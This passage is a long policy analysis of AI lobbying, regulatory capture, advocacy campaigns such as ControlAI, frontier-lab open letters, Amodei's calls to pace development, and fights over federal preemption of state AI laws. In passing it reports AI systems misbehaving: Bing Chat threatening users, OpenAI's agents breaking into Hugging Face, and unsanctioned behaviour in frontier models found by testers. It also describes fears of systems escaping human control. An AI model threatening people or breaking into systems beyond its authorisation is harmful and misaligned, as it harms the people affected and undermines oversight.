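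### Can safety work be used against regulation?

Companies can also influence the law through the technology they build. In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to keep their products outside copyright law. Yew and Judge apply his idea to AI in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that a company can use a protective technology to avoid existing rules, and safety research to influence rules that legislators have not yet written.

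Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. If a company cannot read its users' messages, it saves the cost of handling requests from regulators and the police for them. Google made a related argument during consultation on the EU's AI Act. It wanted developers to prioritize technologies that protect privacy, which it said would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to data the draft required.

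Yew and Judge's argument about safety testing applies more directly to frontier AI. Developers describe testing as a young science, which implies that a detailed law would be premature. Voluntary commitments then take the place of such a law, and the companies that run the tests become the authorities on what a good test is. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which chief executive Dario Amodei called the field's "nascency" a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had used the same word in 2023 when it urged the government to help testing methods mature.

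Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. Encryption, for example, can keep a message private and also save a company money. A convenient claim can also be true. Anthropic later had trouble interpreting its own biology tests, which suggests that its description of the field was accurate.

California's later law supports only part of their account, since legislators made voluntary frameworks compulsory but left each developer to write its own.

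AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* presents the US government's 2024 testing agreements as a sign that companies had persuaded it to let industry expertise lead. The institute notes that much of the industry was fighting SB 1047 at the same time. The contrast is fair, but the agreements also gave officials access to models before release, which they had previously lacked. Officials need to examine the models themselves before they can rely less on developers' claims.

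### How much evidence should come first?

A similar dispute concerns calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom made such a call when he vetoed SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Some academics agree, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to learn from.

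*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these examples and explains why the demand for evidence can defeat its own purpose. Companies hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Other harms are difficult to measure in a laboratory or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and its record gave engineers false confidence.

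Legislators who wait for strong evidence of harm before requiring disclosure may never get that evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, and list 15 goals for them. They also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues make a more personal criticism of a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They found that five of the 17, including Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify them.

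Readers should have known about those interests, but Li's later work shows why a person's interests don't determine whether their argument is right. The California working group she helped lead recommended rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, while Casper and colleagues mainly object to demanding it before a government can require information. A sensible standard would require more evidence for rules that are more costly and harder to reverse. A ban on releasing a model would then need far more justification than a duty to report incidents, which needs little. SB 1047 combined reporting duties with more expensive rules, so the veto blocked both.

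This standard is harder to apply when the first clear evidence could be a disaster, such as an engineered epidemic. For such risks, test results and records of near misses will have to count as evidence, and developers hold most of them.

Tran and colleagues accuse industry of inconsistency because businesses call for evidence-based policy but cite less evidence in their own comments. The accusation would be stronger if they had shown that the same companies did both.

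### The case for listening, and the charge as a weapon

Officials would write worse rules if they shut companies out. Developers know how their models fail, how long it takes to detect an incident and which safeguards are practical. Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable for this reason. Companies also have to follow the rules, so they have an interest in rules that work. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

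Industry tends to give useful and self-serving advice together. The former congressional staffer remembered a hearing where former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A legislator can separate the two only if she has knowledgeable staff of her own.

Opponents of regulation also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations serve their own interests, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. They point to research on Boston, where claims that the regulator had been captured helped justify deregulating the market for taxis and similar services.

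*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives capture as one of several reasons not to create a central AI regulator. Unusually, it expects the pressure to come mainly from teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens, rather than from technology companies, which it says have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Dickinson makes the more familiar argument that the largest technology companies would shape the rules meant to restrain them, and uses it to support relying on existing law.

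Both warnings are reasonable, but neither shows that a government should leave AI alone. Companies powerful enough to write the rules may also be powerful enough to prevent them, and may prefer to have none. Private governance is also vulnerable to capture. Wei and colleagues note that auditors may depend on the companies they assess and attend the same events. The risk of capture is therefore more relevant to how a government designs a regulator than to whether it creates one.

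### Which safeguards are likely to work?

Wei and colleagues consider in-house expertise an urgent need for government and civil society. Companies have helped to pay for some technical posts in government, which gives them influence even when the people in those posts are honest. Public money would remove the dependence on company funding. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that this can work, since its staff have found unsanctioned behaviour in frontier models through their own tests. But they still need developers' consent to access the models, so skilled officials also need a legal right of access. The EU's AI Office now has that right but has yet to show what it can do with it.

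Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address the revolving door. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for all dealings between government and industry, and a clear separation of public and private interests. The news articles they studied included ten revolving-door cases, and in four of them an official still had a stake in a company while in office. A rule requiring officials to sell such holdings would be simple to write and check. Limits on later employment are harder to design, because a strict ban could deter the engineers governments most need to hire. One expert told Wei and colleagues that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict.

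Independent funding would help universities, think tanks and auditors criticise companies without risking their budgets. Researchers also need computing power, and for work on large models they mostly have to use a company's machines or a public alternative. There is little evidence yet on whether independent funding changes what researchers conclude. Philanthropic donors also have opinions about AI, so a group that takes no money from industry may still have a strong reason to please its donors.

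Civil society groups need access early. A policy executive at a European think tank said that the stage before a proposal exists may be the most important, because the first draft sets the terms of the debate. In the drafting of the EU's code of practice, companies got their own workshop long before civil society groups did. Such groups provide plenty of evidence when asked, as the American dockets show. Simply collecting more comments may achieve little, though, because research has found that mass comment campaigns have hardly any measurable effect on final rules. Wider participation also takes time, which is a real drawback when the technology changes every few months.

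Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough to restrain companies. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, but another considered America's lobbying disclosure law effective. Disclosure has at least helped outsiders trace influence, as with the unsigned papers on the EU code and the draft of the June 2026 order.

Governments could make such tracing routine by publishing each draft of a rule, the requests they received, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting each request. Researchers could then test Carpenter's standard on many rules instead of a few, although they would still have to argue about whether each change was bad for the public.

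## How do advocacy groups try to frame the regulation of advanced AI?

Unlike frontier developers, most advocacy groups can't usually get a meeting with a minister, so they put more effort into changing how legislators and voters understand the problem. Companies, investors and governments do this too. By late 2026, five accounts of what AI regulation is for were competing in Washington and London.

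| Frame | Some groups that promote it | Where their money comes from | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Philanthropists and individual donors, including a large cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 | Compulsory testing, a slowdown or a ban |
| Harms already occurring | American Civil Liberties Union, Trades Union Congress, Ada Lovelace Institute | Members, trade unions and the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity | Civil rights, privacy and labour law |
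| Innovation against red tape | Andreessen Horowitz, CCIA, Taxpayers Protection Alliance | Investment income, technology companies, and donors whom the Alliance need not name | Existing law, applied after harm occurs |
| The race with China | American Edge Project | Meta | Fewer rules at home |
| One national standard | Build American AI | Technology investors and executives | A federal law that overrides state laws |

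### What each side says the problem is

Campaigners on catastrophic risk argue that developers are building systems they may be unable to control. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in most fields. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes it as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity". He wants governments to ban it worldwide without restricting AI for defence and science.

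Anthropic's chief executive has similar fears but rejects that remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. This belief is the main source of his disagreement with Miotti. Delaying a superintelligent system by a year could matter a great deal if careful work can make it safe, but would achieve little if nobody can control it.

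Groups concerned with AI's current harms start with the people it has hurt, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that regulators should deal with exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power. The electricity that data centres use has since become part of this argument. *AI Tech Brief* reported that a senior House Democrat from New Jersey had called for a freeze on data centre construction.

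Opponents of new rules say that governments overreact to every major invention. *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses* (McGarry, 2026) compares current fears with those that greeted the printing press and the typewriter. It quotes the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which accuses pessimists of asking Americans to "jettison the freedoms on which the pursuit of happiness depends". *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, accepts that AI has real risks but argues that politicians should have evidence of a specific danger before they restrict an industry. It says that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news and spam, and that no disaster followed.

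The Blaze's argument about false alarms is stronger against predictions of extinction than against rules on hacking. False alarms are a good reason to distrust forecasts, but they count for less against warnings about hacking, because AI agents have now broken into real companies.

Nearly everyone thinks losing the AI race with China would be bad, but they disagree about what winning requires and use the race to support opposite policies. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, uses the race to argue for building more infrastructure. Amodei uses it to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells them, has spent the year arguing against such restrictions, according to Parekh's newsletter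 article *AI* (2026). Miotti argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, China included, so the countries should agree not to build it.

Supporters of a national standard argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. OpenAI used a version of this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The phrase "national standard" leaves open whether federal law would be a ceiling, which states could not exceed, or a floor, which they could build on. Industry groups have mostly campaigned for a ceiling. By December 2026, however, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

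### Three open letters

An open letter gets attention mainly because of who signs it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about what to do could all support it. Campaigners still rely on it. ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement that opens by repeating its claim.

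The Future of Life Institute's letter of October 2025 was more specific. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Miotti notes that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Within a year, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither bill has become law.

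Employees of frontier developers published the third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Within a week there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

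An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs warned that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

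The letter was more credible than one from an outside group because many of its signatories had seen models that officials and campaigners had not. The endorsements make it less clear how much the signatories were asking of the companies. An employer risks little by supporting a tool for a slowdown that may never happen, and an employee risks less by signing a letter that the boss has also signed, as Amodei had.

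OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at about the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He attributed this to the Hugging Face breach, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His statement is therefore not clear evidence that the letter influenced him.

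The employees' letter competed for legislators' attention with two others that summer, each presenting a different issue as urgent. Two weeks earlier, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates had warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026)). Another letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, as part of the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic did not sign it, and responded three days later by warning that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

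### How ControlAI recruits politicians

ControlAI, a British non-profit, approaches legislators one at a time. Its staff send unsolicited emails, brief those who reply, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and take action in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing over 70 politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

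lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who were not already supporters, 48.5% signed after a meeting. About three full-time staff did this work. Email campaigns were much less productive. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

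The figures come from ControlAI, and the assessment comes from members of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The assessors disclose this conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it recruited politicians at one of the fastest rates, about 94 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, but it had well-connected founders and a popular cause, while ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts in December 2024.

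How impressive the politicians' support is depends partly on what they signed. The statement says that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, a striking claim for an MP to endorse. But the signatories ask the government only to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signed was asking for party policy.

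More specific requests have attracted fewer supporters. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. In September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter followed a summer of security breaches, so its support can't all be credited to ControlAI.

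The campaign has changed what Parliament discusses. Torchbearer's assessors could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Tim Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, later proposed an emergency shutdown power, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

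Policy has moved less. The government rejected the shutdown power and the ban, but it put its October proposal for inspecting AI companies into the same cybersecurity bill that ControlAI's supporters had been trying to amend. Their pressure may have contributed, but the breaches and Britain's uncertain access to American models would also explain the proposal.

ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers and peers, who can raise an issue but rarely decide government policy. Industry concentrates on ministers and has far more access to them than ControlAI does. Torchbearer's assessors counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. These figures don't show that ministers followed industry's advice, and some of the meetings were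 probably about investment.

Torchbearer's assessors acknowledge that signatures are different from policy. The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years, with the support of a coalition of over 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. This suggests that private briefings can start a campaign, but that winning a law may take a much larger public movement, which PauseAI UK is trying to build. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march past developers' offices in February 2026 and volunteers' meetings with members of the European Parliament.

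### Bills ready to introduce

Advocacy groups also write legislation, which saves a sympathetic politician time and gives the group control over the first draft. ControlAI worked with parliamentary lawyers on a bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites any MP to introduce the bill. Sobel did so on 8 September, under a procedure that lets backbenchers briefly argue for a new law.

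According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously harm British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. Defining it by harm fits the national security frame and avoids a technical argument about intelligence. But a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build superintelligence. The ban's effect on ordinary AI research would depend largely on how broadly ministers defined a precursor.

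Miotti says that ControlAI shared a draft with congressional offices from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own ban in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause the training of advanced AI systems until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. The pause would generally cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold the EU uses for its strictest duties. It would therefore stop work on many models that are not considered superintelligent, although Miotti had promised to leave other AI development alone. This difference suggests that Sanders and Casar did not simply adopt ControlAI's text.

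### What polls can show

Campaigners use polls to persuade politicians that regulation is popular. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, while only 2% think it is too slow.

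These are large majorities, and the agreement between parties makes them more useful to advocates. But people can support a rule in a survey without caring enough to change their vote. An NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin, who strongly favours regulation, thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

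The two claims are compatible because a voter can say that several issues mattered a lot. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about their electricity bill would have counted towards the total even if they had no opinion on frontier models. Advocates of pre-release testing can fairly say that the public wants stricter rules, but not that half the electorate voted for them.

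### Do the messages change minds?

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people different messages and compare their answers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with.

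This is direct evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, at least among the public. A legislature has limited time, however, so one bill can displace another even if legislators care about both. So far there is little sign in American legislation that extinction risk has displaced present harms. Congress has passed a law against non-consensual intimate images but none on testing frontier models. The objection applies better to the Bletchley Park summit, whose agreement with companies covered only frontier models.

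Reading headlines in a survey is also very different from spending an hour with a campaigner. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, a setting closer to a briefing. It notes that little work has tested whether structured arguments change people's beliefs about existential risk. The design has limits, because people who attend a talk on the subject are already interested in it, and some may give the answer they think the speaker wants.

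Fear may not be the best way to build support for AI regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that one of the strongest predictors of support for legal rules was whether people thought existing EU regulation was adequate. People who saw AI mainly as a risk relied more on ideology and emotion, while those who saw it as an opportunity paid more attention to what a policy contained. These correlations don't prove that changing people's views of existing rules would change their support for new ones, but they suggest that campaigners could reach optimists by explaining a gap in the law without first convincing them that AI may kill everyone.

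Legislators may respond differently from the public, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites much less often. Most of the evidence about elites' views comes from their own statements. J.D. Vance attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit, but by September 2026 he was telling companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". According to Mondaq, the British Labour MP Darren Jones wrote that governments must step in over superintelligence whether or not the industry's warnings were genuine.

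Their language had moved towards the catastrophic-risk frame, but campaigners were only one possible cause. The Hugging Face breach and the resignation of Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon had both made news in the weeks before. Vance's new language did not mean a new policy, since he was still praising voluntary cooperation later that month.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei said he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, which brought the idea of a slowdown to a much larger audience. He had already moved some way in this direction in June, when he argued that the government should require tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

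Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He thought this was already beginning and could make progress too fast for researchers to understand. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

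He proposed that:

1. Each company give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

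Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman wrote the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*). Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman had committed OpenAI only to the first step, which a company can take without its competitors, and Musk had made no commitment.

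Governments were less receptive. Trump refused the proposal, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. The complaint had some basis, since the essay offered cooperation while also supporting export controls. Slowing AI everywhere requires both countries, and the parts of the plan that might reassure Washington are likely to offend Beijing.

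The White House Accord followed 17 days later, and Amodei cites it as support for steps similar to those he proposed. But it does not promise evaluators employee-like access or limit the pace of development. The essay may have influenced the accord, although developers had first promised the White House outside testing in 2023.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined legislation based on the idea. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the legislation would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Parekh reports that the company was also applying a 14-day version of the waiting period.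 Both measures slow Anthropic down in a competitive race, but they are voluntary, and the company could change course.

The new proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative *National Review*. Casar objected from the left that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and promoted his own ban. As with ControlAI's campaign, a general warning drew support more easily than a specific rule. By early December, Congress had three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models, but Democrats had also just won both chambers, so it is hard to say how much the essays contributed.

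### Who gains, and who pays?

Critics on the left and right suspect that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic. McGarry cites David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, who says such regulation would shelter the company's market share from competition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only large companies could afford to comply. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

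The charge has some merit. A leading company would gain from rules that made it expensive for others to catch up. It would also gain from an agreement that let all the leading companies keep selling their current models while spending less on new ones. Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California did.

A limit on the pace of AI development falls mainly on the leading company. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using its best model to build the next one, a competitor behind it would have time to catch up. Whether pacing rules protect leaders depends on their design, since a limit that applied only at the frontier would help followers, while a costly licence for everyone would hurt them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and his interest in the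 outcome is a good reason for someone else to write the rule.

Critics have also objected to the role of donors. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was paying for a fellowship that placed technology policy staff in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared these staff would steer officials from present risks towards distant ones. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, denied promoting a policy agenda.

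A donor who pays a fellow's salary chooses which subject gets extra staff. An office with a free expert on frontier AI will probably spend more time on it, even if the fellow's advice is honest. Industry money for such posts has the same effect.

The American Conservative makes a related accusation about METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. It says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine gives no evidence that these connections affected METR's findings. It also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, the direct payment is a more obvious threat to independence than a connection through a donor.

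Industry groups face the complaint that they use ordinary people to hide a company's role. The American Edge Project presented itself as a coalition that included small businesses, and warned that regulating American technology companies would help China. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Facebook had funded it. The local business owners who spoke for the group may have been sincere, but legislators who heard from them could easily have mistaken one company's campaign for a popular movement.

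ControlAI also helps members of the public send emails they might not otherwise have written, but an MP who receives one can easily find out which organisation prompted it and what that organisation wants. A group that names its funders gives legislators a fair chance to discount what it says, but many groups on every side of the AI debate still don't name theirs.

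## What have lobbying and election money achieved?

By December 2026, Congress had still not passed the law that much of the AI industry wanted most, one overriding state rules on AI. The industry's election money had helped defeat one prominent state legislator, and most of the congressional candidates the industry backed had won, though many would have won anyway. It is harder to find out whether the prospect of such spending made other legislators more cautious.

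### What lobbying reports reveal and conceal

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file public reports every quarter. Each report lists the lobbyists, the subjects they raised and the amount spent, but not the individual officials they spoke to or the amount spent on each subject.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier examines a report on $60,000 that Microsoft paid a Washington lobbying firm in late 2024. The three lobbyists were all lawyers, one of whom had worked for the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and another for Mitch McConnell, the former Republican leader in the Senate. One entry lists AI with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader can't tell whether the lobbyists spent the whole quarter on AI or mentioned it once. Searching many reports at once doesn't solve this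 problem, because "safety" can refer to children online or to AI systems that escape control, and older reports that mention federal preemption mostly concern banks.

The reports also leave out which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Both Anthropic and Nvidia listed export controls in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic favours restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia opposes them. Adding up their spending on the issue would therefore combine opposing campaigns.

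Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending for that quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. The three figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the lobbying law's. The companies' figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

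OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, almost double its spending a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which relays the Financial Times. Adding the third quarter brings the nine-month totals to $3.75 million for OpenAI and $5.64 million for Anthropic. Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023, and it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year.

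Older technology companies have long spent this much or more. Meta spent $5.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, the most of any company in Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. These companies also lobby on matters such as tariffs and app stores, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying.

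Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to obtain government help for their industry. OpenAI, for example, raised both safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Kak's description is better than that of Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is too simple because Anthropic has supported several AI laws.

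Lobbying reports can't show whether the lobbying worked. The best evidence of success is still the shorter review period in the June 2026 order, which would not have appeared in any lobbying report.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It is a good test of the industry's power because OpenAI, the Trump administration and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz have all pushed for a single national standard. Their proposals became narrower over time.

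| Date | Proposal | What it would override | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in Congress | State AI laws, for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Nothing directly, but agencies would challenge state laws in court and withhold funds | Agencies carried it out slowly and in part |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | State laws on AI development, for three years | The two sponsors went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act |
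| Later in 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not passed |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline for a revised bill | Only state laws weaker than the federal one | Awaits the new Congress |

The law firm Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) describes the Senate vote as a sign of how contested preemption was, even among Republicans. Opposition to preemption was probably weaker than the margin suggests, because senators were rejecting a ten-year ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, and some would have accepted a different bargain. Senator Ted Cruz kept working for a version of preemption, and by November 2025 Republicans were promoting new language in Congress (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

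After that second attempt also failed, President Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose their share of federal broadband money, according to Wilson Elser's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* (2026). Mondaq's *March 2026* puts that money at about $21 billion.

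The order itself invalidated no state law. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, but the task force had filed no lawsuits by March. By May, the Commerce Department's list and the steps the order required from two regulators had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July, one of those regulators, the Federal Trade Commission, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

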